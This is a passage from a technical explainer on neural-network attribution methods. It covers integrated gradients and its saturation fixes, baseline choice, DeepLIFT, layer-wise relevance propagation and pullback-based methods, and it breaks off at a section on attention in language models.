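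Paths other than the straight line also satisfy these two axioms. For min(1, x1 + x2), one could first raise x1 from 0 to 1 and then x2. The output would reach 1 before x2 changed, so x1 would get the full score of 1 and x2 would get 0. These scores are also complete. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add a symmetry requirement: two inputs that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, must get equal scores. They prove that the straight line is the only path that guarantees this for every function.

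The proof covers only methods that use a single path. Averaging over every order in which the features could change, one at a time, also treats interchangeable inputs equally, and economists had long used both approaches to divide the cost of a shared project. The two can give different results. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives x1 the whole score, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line, while averaging over the two orders gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. They also object that the average takes too much computation, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore an enormous number of orders.

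### The evidence from 2016

Sundararajan and colleagues first compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient on GoogleNet. They used 100 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They chose images whose boxes covered less than two thirds of the picture and whose score dropped significantly when they blacked out the box. On 82 of the 100, integrated gradients put a larger share of the score inside the box than the plain gradient did, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. They note that the surroundings can be real evidence. The leaf under a cabbage butterfly, for example, also had high scores.

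In another test, a small language model that predicts the next word gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66, while the plain gradient gave it −0.0009.

| Word | the | shareholders | claimed | more | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.181 | −0.136 | 0.189 | 0.661 | 0.532 |
| Gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 | 0.0031 |

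Softmax shrinks gradients least at a probability of 0.5, so at 0.53 the tiny gradients must come from saturation inside the network. This single sentence is therefore better evidence of internal saturation than the camera photograph, which the network recognised with near certainty.

The most convincing result, because it could be checked against the network's design, came from a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. Several carbon atoms in one molecule had exactly the same score, 0.0043, although they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to find that the network had only one convolutional layer, too few to take each atom's neighbours fully into account.

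### Saturation along the path

Integrated gradients doesn't rely only on gradients from the plateau, but most of the path may still lie on it. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, the logit for a photograph of a harvester rose during the first third of the path and stayed almost flat for the rest.

A plateau in the logit can change the heatmap a great deal unless every derivative is zero there. Large positive and negative terms often cancel in the total, leaving the sum almost unchanged, but they don't cancel in each pixel's score.

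To measure this, Miglani and colleagues split each path into a rising part and a flat part at the point where the logit had made 90 per cent of its rise, then computed integrated gradients for each part. In Inception-v3, the vector of scores from the flat part was about 2.5 times as long as the one from the rising part. In ResNet-50 and VGG-19 it was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long. The full Inception-v3 heatmap was also more similar to the flat part's heatmap (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the rising part's (0.63). A cosine similarity of 1 means that two maps have the same pattern.

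Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, give another example, in which the output hardly changed after 30 per cent of the path but the gradients stayed large. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Averaged over 100 images, integrated gradients built up most of its absolute score early in the path. Both findings can be true, because the plateau in Inception-v3 begins, on average, at 28 per cent of the path, so a score that builds up mostly in the first half could still come largely from the plateau.

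Integrated gradients also depend on whether the traced output is a logit or a probability. Miglani and colleagues traced logits, and they point out that softmax can suppress the gradients on a plateau where the probability is close to 1. This suppression ruins the plain gradient of a confident prediction, but it can make integrated gradients cleaner. It does not help if the probability levels off well below 1.

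### Giving the plateau less weight

The simplest remedy is to leave out the plateau. Miglani and colleagues propose Split Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients only until the output has made 90 per cent of its rise, so the scores add up to 90 per cent of the change. To test the maps, they blanked out pixels from the highest-scored to the lowest, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. The area rose from 0.249 to 0.284 in Inception-v3, from 0.146 to 0.171 in ResNet-50 and from 0.128 to 0.142 in VGG-19. The maps also changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the image.

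Gradients on a plateau are not always noise, though. For min(1, x1) + x2 − x3 at (2, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the output stops rising halfway along the path. Integrated gradients gives the scores 1, 1 and −1, and setting each input alone to zero would lower the output by exactly these amounts. Cutting the path where the plateau begins would halve the scores of x2 and x3, even though the full scores were right. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path, and comparing the two heatmaps when the plateau contributes a lot, which is safer than always discarding the plateau.

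Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace the cut-off with a continuous weight. They multiply each gradient by the slope of the output along the path, so that gradients count most where the output changes fastest:

IDGi = (xi − bi) · integral from α = 0 to 1 of (∂F/∂xi) · (dF/dα)

Because the important stretch can be very short, their program first measures the output at 50 evenly spaced points and then places another 50 mostly where the output rose. They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. One measure was the insertion score, which reflects how quickly the class's probability recovers as the highest-scored pixels return to a blurred image. In ResNet-101, integrated gradients scored 0.498, Split Integrated Gradients 0.535 and their method 0.592. Their method did better than the four other methods in all twelve comparisons,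 but some of the gain came from the placement of the points. In a separate test, the weights alone raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and better placement then raised it to 0.586.

### Changing the path or the way each step divides the credit

Guided Integrated Gradients, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, bends the path to avoid large gradients that have little to do with the object. At each step, it changes only the 10 per cent of pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives among those that have not yet reached their final values, so the most sensitive pixels change last. The researchers compared the maps with human annotations of where the objects were, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an Inception network on ImageNet, the score rose from 0.655 to 0.712, though Grad-CAM scored higher, at 0.761.

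On photographs of diseased retinas, the same change lowered the result from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 evenly spaced points, called anchors, raised it to 0.863. The path also depends on the gradients, so a program cannot compute the steps for an image in parallel.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep the path and change how each step divides the credit. IDGI stands for Important Direction Gradient Integration. They reason that only movement in the direction of the gradient changes the output, and that any sideways movement adds noise to the scores. If the output changes by d during a step and the gradient at its start is (g1, g2, …), input i gets

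d · gi² / (sum over all inputs j of gj²)

Steps on a plateau have almost no effect because d is close to zero there. The method can use any path, and it raised the insertion score of all three path methods tested, on all 11 networks. For Inception-v3 with the straight path, the score rose from 0.348 to 0.478.

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, or ERIG (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), also divides the output change at each step among the inputs, but in proportion to exp(gi²/τ). With τ usually set to 3, the shares are almost equal when the gradients are small and concentrated on a few inputs when some gradients are large. On six ImageNet networks, ERIG roughly matched IDGI in removal tests and overlapped the object's outline better than every rival. On ResNet-101, the overlap was 0.162, compared with 0.078 for integrated gradients and 0.021 for IDGI.

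Myana and colleagues also report that when they disturbed the image slightly, ERIG's scores were about 47 times as stable as the next best method's. Two of their three stability measures use the absolute change in the scores, which favours a method that spreads small positive shares over all the pixels. On the third, which uses relative change, ERIG was about 12 times as stable as the next best method in ResNet-101 but only 1.4 times as stable in the transformer ViT-Base.

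*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the path instead. It uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between image and baseline into patterns ordered by size. The path introduces the largest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. The researchers compared ten methods on three image collections and three networks, using the insertion score minus the corresponding score for deleting pixels. Their method came first in seven of the nine combinations. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, it scored 0.342, compared with 0.159 for integrated gradients, and took only 16 per cent longer. In a small trial on text, however, it approached the quality of integrated gradients only when its path was nearly straight.

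Neither 2026 study tested the other's method or Integrated Decision Gradients, so their results do not establish which is best.

### The same function under each rule

Removal tests compare heatmaps as a whole, but a function with a known formula can show what each rule does with the credit. Take

f(x1, x2, x3) = min(1, 2·x1 + x2)

at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Either x1 or x2 alone would be enough to bring the output to 1, x1 has twice the weight of x2, and the function ignores x3.

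| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 (ignored) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Split Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, no anchors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IDGI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1 |

Guided Integrated Gradients gives no credit to x1, the stronger feature, which is hard to defend. It moves x2 first because x2 has the smaller derivative, and the output has already reached 1 by the time x1 starts to move. Anchors would bring the scores closer to 0.67 and 0.33, which may be one reason they helped so much on the retinal images.

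Integrated Decision Gradients keeps the 2:1 ratio, but its scores add up to 3 when the output has changed by only 1. By the chain rule, the scores add up to the integral of (dF/dα)², which generally differs from the change in output. The method therefore doesn't satisfy completeness in general, although Walker and colleagues state that it does. This doesn't affect a rescaled heatmap, but it rules the method out for dividing up an actual quantity, such as an insurance premium.

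ERIG gives the ignored input 16 per cent of the credit, because exp(0) is 1, not 0. This breaks another of the 2017 axioms, Sensitivity(b), which requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. In an image, it adds a faint uniform layer of credit over every pixel. Subtracting the smallest score before drawing the map removes this layer from the picture, but the underlying scores still include it.

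IDGI and ERIG also drop the factor (xi − bi), so a feature can get a nonzero score even if it is the same in the input and the baseline. For the tiger's probability at (5, 0, 1), IDGI would give spots about 0.14 of the total of 0.667, even though neither the image nor the baseline has spots. The score would be positive because squaring the gradient removes its sign. Dropping the factor can be an advantage in photographs, because it lets IDGI highlight black pixels, which gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline can never do.

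### Averaging over random noise

SmoothGrad averages gradients as well, but over n noisy copies of the input instead of along a path:

score of input i = average over the n copies of ∂F/∂xi at the point x + noise

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that it satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only derivatives of the function. But it uses no baseline, so its scores don't necessarily add up to a change in output.

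On a plateau, the average is the share of copies that the noise pushes past the edge, multiplied by the slope beyond it. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where noise of 0.1 was far too weak, the edge is 1 away and the slope beyond it is 1. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes 2.3 per cent of the copies past the edge, so the score is 0.023. A standard deviation of 1 raises the score to 0.16, but noise that strong can make a photograph unrecognisable.

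Adding noise to an image is even less likely to move it off the plateau, because the noise changes each pixel independently and most of it cancels out. If a saturated unit responds to the average of 10,000 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every pixel moves that average by only about 0.01. Dimming the image moves it off the plateau easily, because all the pixels change in the same direction.

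SmoothGrad can also be combined with a path method by computing integrated gradients for every noisy copy of the input and averaging them. The averaged attributions add up to the average output of the copies minus the output at the baseline. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' comparison with human annotations, this raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.655 to 0.773 on ImageNet but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.637 on the retina photographs. The researchers suggest that sparser maps may suit the retina task better. The combination also takes a lot of computation, since 50 copies with 200 steps each require 10,000 backward passes for one image.

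### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the part of integrated gradients that users can most easily get wrong, because it determines what the scores explain. The small classifier at (5, 0, 1) shows how much depends on it:

| Baseline | x1 (stripes) | x2 (spots) | x3 (fur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), nothing | 0.637 | 0 | 0.029 |
| (0, 5, 1), a leopard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the leopard as the baseline, spots get half the credit for "tiger" because the leopard has them and the image doesn't. Fur gets no credit because both animals have it. Both rows are correct. The first shows why the image is a tiger rather than an empty scene, and the second shows why it is a tiger rather than a leopard.

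Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the scores explain almost the whole output. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, like a black image or a text whose word embeddings are all zero. Otherwise, the baseline could be a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that the network's output for "elephant" is zero, and the scores would partly describe the microscope. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image and random examples from the training set.

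No baseline is best in every case. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared integrated gradients computed from a black image, averaged over a black and a white image, and averaged over two random images.

| Agreement with human annotations | Black | Black and white | Two random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images photographs | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
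| Retina photographs | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

The random images did best on ordinary photographs and worst on retinas. A user with a real alternative in mind, such as a healthy retina, can use it as the baseline and know what the scores mean. Otherwise, it is sensible to compute scores for several baselines and trust only the features that score highly with all of them.

### Unnatural inputs along the path

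A network's training data may include dark photographs, but it never includes a word whose embedding is 30 per cent of its normal size, or 30 per cent of a carbon atom. Integrated gradients uses the network's responses to such inputs to explain its response to a real one. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to removal tests, arguing that the output might fall only because the altered image was unlike anything in the training data.

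In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues reply that a network treats its inputs as continuous numbers even where only 0 and 1 are meaningful. They speculate that scaling up the input switches on the network's ReLUs one after another, so that the path covers most of the events that lead to the prediction. They did not test this explanation of how the method could work.

One way to test the objection is with paths that stay close to realistic images. Two of the methods that Kim, Lee and colleagues compared do this with a separately trained generative model. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, they scored 0.150 and 0.160, close to the straight line's 0.159. A path that gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the image scored 0.312, even though blurred photographs are not natural either. Unrealistic images may therefore matter less than the order in which information appears, but the result could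 also reflect the quality of the generative models.

### The number of steps

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the true change, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the sum against the true change and add steps if the two are not close.

Very confident predictions need more steps if the user traces the probability, because it rises within a short stretch of the path. At (5, 0, 1), ten steps give the small classifier a total of 0.543 instead of 0.667, and 50 steps give 0.643. With ten steps at (60, 0, 1), the probability is almost 1 before the first step ends, and the total is only 0.00014. With 300 steps, the total is still about 7 per cent too low.

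Two changes make the calculation more accurate. The first is to take each gradient in the middle of its step instead of at the end, which gives a total of 0.670 at (5, 0, 1) with ten steps. The second is to trace the log-odds, which removes the short stretch in this classifier because the derivative for stripes is then 2 everywhere on the path. Ten steps then give stripes their exact contribution of 120 at (60, 0, 1).

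Scores can have the correct sum and still be wrong, because an error in one feature's score can offset an error in another's. The check is useless for IDGI and ERIG, because both methods divide up the measured change in output at each step, so their scores always add up to the right total, even with a single step. An alternative for these methods is to double the number of steps and see whether the heatmap changes.

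## DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated gradients needs many backward passes because it samples the slope at many points between the baseline and the input. Methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation need only one. They replace the derivative at each layer with another rule, so that a unit can pass a score back even where its slope is zero.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues first proposed in 2016 and extended in 2017, begins with two forward passes, one on the baseline and one on the input. The program records every unit's value in both and takes the difference. The backward pass then uses these differences to compute a multiplier for each connection:

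multiplier from x to y = (contribution of x to the change in y) / (change in x)

A DeepLIFT multiplier is an input's contribution to the change in output divided by the change in that input, with both changes measured from a baseline. A derivative is the same ratio for an infinitely small change. Multipliers also combine like derivatives: DeepLIFT multiplies them along each path from input to output, then adds the results. An input's score is its total multiplier times its difference from the baseline. The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to the difference between the network's output and its baseline output.

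For a layer that multiplies by weights, the multiplier is the weight. For a unit that applies a nonlinear function f to a single number, the Rescale rule sets

multiplier = (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0)

where z is the number that enters the unit for the actual input and z0 is the number that enters it for the baseline. If the two are almost equal, the program uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

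The function min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows how this gets past a plateau:

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| ReLU of that | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The derivative of the ReLU at −1 is zero, but its multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5. The output subtracts the ReLU, and each input enters the ReLU with a weight of −1, so each input's total multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Both inputs changed by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. For min(1, 2·x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the same steps give 0.67 for x1 and 0.33 for x2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores in both cases.

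Finite ratios also smooth out sudden jumps in the scores. For the ReLU that switches on when x exceeds 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x passes that threshold. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1, which equals the unit's output.

In *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation to integrated gradients. DeepLIFT takes the average slope of each nonlinear unit separately, whereas integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods often gave similar results.

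### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule can give misleading scores when positive and negative contributions cancel inside a unit. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), which a network can compute as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, the ReLU receives −2 and outputs 0, as it does at the baseline. Its multiplier is therefore 0, so x1 gets the full score of 1 and x2 gets 0, even though setting either input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

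The RevealCancel rule separates the change in the number entering a unit into a positive part P and a negative part N. It measures the effect of each part in both possible orders and takes the average:

effect of P = ½ · (f(z0 + P) − f(z0)) + ½ · (f(z0 + N + P) − f(z0 + N))

The effect of N has the same formula with P and N exchanged. In the example, P is 1, from x1, and N is −3, from x2. Adding P first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, while adding it after N leaves the output at 0, so the effect of P is the average change, 0.5. Adding N first leaves the output at 0, while adding it after P lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the effect of N is −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so the contribution of x1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and that of x2 is −(−0.5) = 0.5.

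Considering the positive and negative contributions separately can also add noise. If a ReLU receives contributions of 5 and −6, it stays off, and the Rescale rule gives both a score of zero. RevealCancel gives them 2.5 and −2.5. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer Rescale where a unit that stays off has probably just detected nothing.

"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" reports tests of both DeepLIFT rules on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy. The task was to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image. The pixels erased for each method were those it scored higher for the original digit than for the target. Over 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the log-odds towards the target more than the other backward methods did.

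We can learn little about saturation from this result. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input, so Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that plateaus are uncommon in this task. DeepLIFT did worse when Rescale replaced RevealCancel, so DeepLIFT's advantage came from separating positive and negative contributions.

The second experiment in the DeepLIFT paper used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, with up to three copies of each of two short patterns inserted. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present, which resembles min(x1, x2). Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave one of the patterns a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, and keeping Rescale in the convolutional layers reduced the noise. The researchers knew where the patterns were because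 they had inserted them, so this is stronger evidence than a heatmap that looks right, although the network was small.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) had proposed a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The backward pass starts with the value of the output, which they call its relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below, then among the units of the next layer down. If unit i has value xi and feeds unit j with weight wij, and zj is the total that enters unit j including its bias, then i receives

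share of i = (xi · wij / zj) · relevance of j

A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units above it. For the small classifier with input (5, 0, 1), logit A is 11. Stripes contribute 10 and fur contributes 1, so their relevance scores are 10 and 1.

Dividing by zj can produce very large shares when zj is close to zero. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives 3 and −2.99, the total is 0.01 and the shares are 300 and −299. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant ε to zj if it is positive and subtract ε if it is negative. With ε = 0.1, the shares become about 27.3 and −27.2, but they add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost. A second version avoids this loss by dividing the relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. If it passes relevance only through the positive ones, it is called the z+ rule.

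In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, apart from the effect of ε. To see why, write dj for the derivative of the traced logit with respect to unit j's output, and suppose that j's relevance is its output times dj. If the ReLU is on, its output equals zj, so the share of unit i is

(xi · wij / zj) · zj · dj = xi · wij · dj

Adding up these shares gives xi times the sum of wij · dj over the active units. By the chain rule, that is xi times the logit's derivative with respect to xi. A ReLU that is off outputs zero, so it passes on no relevance, and it also blocks the derivative. At the top, the relevance is the logit, which is its value times a derivative of 1. Relevance therefore equals value times derivative in every layer down to the input.

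The method therefore has the same problem with saturation inside the network. The proof by Ancona and colleagues also covers the case where biases keep their own share of the relevance. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the constant 1 then receives all the relevance and both inputs score zero. Without biases, a ReLU network's output cannot level off as the whole input grows, because doubling the input doubles the output, but single inputs can still saturate. In min(x3, x1 + x2) at (1, 1, 1), x3 scores 1 and the other two inputs score zero, although setting both of them to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

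DeepLIFT does not always avoid this problem. Ancona and colleagues show that its Rescale rule with a baseline of zeros is the same as layer-wise relevance propagation if the network has no biases and its nonlinear functions output 0 when their input is 0. For min(x3, x1 + x2), the Rescale rule also gives all the attribution to x3, whereas RevealCancel gives 0.5 to x3 and 0.25 each to x1 and x2.

For functions other than ReLU, the basic rule replaces the derivative with f(z)/z. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when z is near zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the method failed to produce meaningful maps for sigmoid networks, and they suspect these large ratios are the reason.

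Output saturation is easier to avoid. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes the usual practice of first removing any final softmax, so the relevance starts as a logit and does not shrink as the probability approaches 1. The shift objection to logits still applies. In the shifted version of the small classifier, fur would get all the relevance for "tiger".

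The method also treats an input of zero as absence. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two digit classifiers, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The researchers adjusted the biases so that both made the same predictions. The gradients were identical, but layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input gave different maps, because zero meant black in one network and white in the other. DeepLIFT with a black image as the baseline would give both networks the same scores, since its rules use only differences from the baseline.

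### Two networks with the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that replacing derivatives layer by layer breaks implementation invariance. Their 2017 paper gives two small networks that produce the same output for every input:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. In f, the subtraction of 1 happens inside the last ReLU, whose multiplier of 0.5 halves both scores. In g, it happens inside a ReLU that takes only x1 as input, so it reduces only x1's score.

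Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the difference to finite ratios not obeying the chain rule. But the rule does hold in the formula they print, because the intermediate differences cancel when a single chain of units connects two quantities. The problem appears only where a unit combines several inputs, as the last ReLU does here.

They also report that layer-wise relevance propagation gives the two networks different scores, but this depends on how the method handles biases. If it reassigns the biases' shares to the inputs, the scores match DeepLIFT's. If it leaves those shares with the biases, both networks get 3 and −1, because the method then equals gradient times input, which gives equivalent networks the same scores.

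Products cause a similar problem. A common rule splits a product's relevance equally between the two units being multiplied. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) applies this rule to x1·x2·x3 when the product is 24. The inputs score 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (x1·x2)·x3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as x1·(x2·x3). In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

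One reply is that an explanation should also describe how a network computes its function. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) presents layer-wise relevance propagation's explicit use of the layered structure as a feature. An engineer who wants to repair a network may well care whether it subtracts 1 early or late, even if the outputs are the same either way.

This reply is reasonable for scores given to internal units, but weaker for scores given to inputs, which people read as influence on the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows how far such scores can differ from actual influence. The researchers took a network in which some regions of the image had no connection to the output. They inserted a layer in which one unit held the summed activity from those regions and another held its negative, so that the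 two cancelled in the next layer. The function stayed the same, but under the z+ rule most of the relevance moved to the disconnected regions. The way a network computes its output cannot justify giving credit to pixels that could never affect it. For example, if an output is 1 + 9 − 9, the z+ rule ignores the −9 and gives the 9 nine tenths of the credit. The basic rule gives the two terms scores of 9 and −9, which cancel further back toward the input.

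### Clear pictures that depend little on the weights

Some modified rules produce much clearer pictures than the gradient, often with crisp outlines of the object. Guided backpropagation, for example, blocks the backward signal at a ReLU if the ReLU was off or the signal is negative. It does not fix saturation, however. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that, like deconvolution, it gives both inputs of min(1, x1 + x2) a score of zero at (1, 1).

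The clarity of these heatmaps is misleading. Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones changes its decisions drastically, but *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that the heatmaps from many modified rules stay nearly identical. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that DeepLIFT was the only modified method they tested that did not have this kind of problem. They attribute the other methods' failures to the backward signal converging to the same pattern, wherever it started, as it passes through many layers.

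A rule that keeps only positive values can produce similar maps for different classes. Suppose each layer has two units and turns scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers, starting scores of (1, 0) for one class become (14, 13), and starting scores of (0, 1) for another become (13, 14). The two maps look almost alike once rescaled.

Convergence explains why the maps ignore the class and the later layers, but not why they look like the photograph. The 2025 paper attributes the resemblance to the removal of negative values, which aligns the backward signal with the input. This happens even in a single layer with random weights. A ReLU without a bias is active only if its weights match the input at least slightly, so the weights of all active units share a small component in the direction of the input. If every backward signal is positive, adding up these weights reinforces the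 shared component, while their other differences cancel out, so the sum resembles the input. In an ordinary gradient, positive and negative signals mix, and most of the shared component cancels too.

On this account, such a map shows what information the network used from the input, and its brightness is not a score. That would explain why these maps have helped to reveal misleading features in some networks. It also means that a doctor should not read a crisp outline as evidence that the outlined area raised the probability of a diagnosis.

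### Holding gates and normalisers fixed

Newer methods adapt the backward pass to transformers, which use smoother units and normalise their values in every layer. A common normaliser, RMSNorm, divides each value by the root mean square of all the values. For the values 3 and 4, the root mean square is about 3.54, so the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Doubling both values also doubles the divisor, so the output stays the same. The same is true for any other positive factor, so the gradient-times-input scores for the two values, 0.54 and −0.54, add up to zero.

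*RelP* (2025), which scores components inside language models, calls this kind of loss "relevance collapse" and treats the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. The first value then scores 0.85 and the second 0. These scores add up to the output, but they no longer show that a larger second value would have lowered the first output.

Gates can be treated similarly. GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, multiplies its input z by a gate between 0 and 1. At z = −1 the gate is 0.159, so the output is −0.159. The slope there is −0.083, so slope times input gives +0.083, which has the wrong sign. Treating the gate as a constant gives −0.159, which matches the output. The gate equals f(z)/z, the same ratio that layer-wise relevance propagation uses.

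Several methods use these rules. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies them to Gemma-4, an open language model, to trace a change in its predictions back to edits in its reasoning. *Playing the network backward* (2026) holds the normalisers' statistics and the GELU gates constant by computing them from a copy of the values that is cut off from the backward pass. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, adds a check that stops the program if any normaliser still uses its ordinary backward step.

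*MambaLIFT* (2026) extends DeepLIFT's finite differences to normalisers, so that changes in the divisor also receive credit. When two quantities are multiplied, it credits each with its own change times the midpoint of the other. If a goes from 1 to 3 and b from 1 to 2, their product rises by 5; a gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 and b gets 1 × 2 = 2. According to the paper, scores with the correct total can still be unfaithful to the network.

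*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2026) offers a general account of these methods. For a given input, it treats the network as a linear map, with the gates, normalisers and attention weights fixed at their values for that input. The "pullback" traces the output back through that map, ignoring how those values depend on the input. In a ReLU network, the pullback equals the gradient because a ReLU's slope is the same as its gate.

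Double Pullback modifies the gradient calculation by softening the ReLU gates during the backward pass. A ReLU that receives z passes back a fraction Φ(z/τ) of the signal, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ sets the softness. In one pass, this approximates the average gate over slightly different inputs, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients over many passes. The method then adds twice the result to the image and repeats the calculation.

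The tests used photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 images for ResNet50 and for PVT, an image transformer, and 500 for VGG11. The main measure was infidelity, the average squared error in using the scores to predict how much the logit will change after part of the image is replaced, so lower values are better.

| Infidelity | ResNet50 | VGG11 | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 597.7 | 378.2 | 48.6 |
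| Gradient times input | 422.6 | 315.4 | 67.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 429.7 | 317.8 | 69.1 |
| Soft Pullback | 65.0 | 54.2 | 8.6 |
| Double Pullback | 64.1 | 35.1 | 3.9 |

The comparison is unfair to DeepLIFT and gradient times input, because the measure multiplies each score by the change in the input. If a logit is 2·x and x falls from 3 to 0, multiplying the gradient by this change correctly gives a fall of 2 × 3 = 6. Gradient times input already includes the 3, so its score is 6, and the measure multiplies by 3 again to predict a fall of 18. The table still shows that DeepLIFT and gradient times input behave almost identically on these networks, so finite ratios made little difference to the average image.

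The plain gradient is a fairer baseline, though infidelity also depends on the overall size of the scores. The correlation between scores and actual changes, which doesn't depend on that size, was higher for the Double Pullback than for the gradient on ResNet50 (0.105 versus 0.015) and VGG11 (0.061 versus 0.017), but lower on the transformer (0.034 versus 0.053). The improvement on the two convolutional networks must come from softening, since the unsoftened pullback equals the gradient there. On the transformer, where holding gates and normalisers fixed changes the result, the evidence is mixed.

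Some of the clearer maps depend little on the class. In the same tables, ResNet50's deconvolution maps for the correct class and for a random other class had a correlation of 1.000, compared with −0.070 for the Double Pullback.

Softening also helps only near the edge of a plateau. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the ReLU receives −1 and, with τ = 1, passes back 16 per cent of the signal. Multiplying this by each input's value gives a score of 0.16. At (5, 5), the ReLU receives −9 and passes back almost nothing, while DeepLIFT's Rescale rule still gives each input 0.5.

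## Saturated attention in language models

The transformers behind language models have a softmax in every attention head as well as at the output. Tracing a logit or the log-odds avoids saturation in the final softmax, but the backward pass still goes through the ones in the attention heads. Where one of those is saturated, part of the signal is lost.

### What an attention head computes

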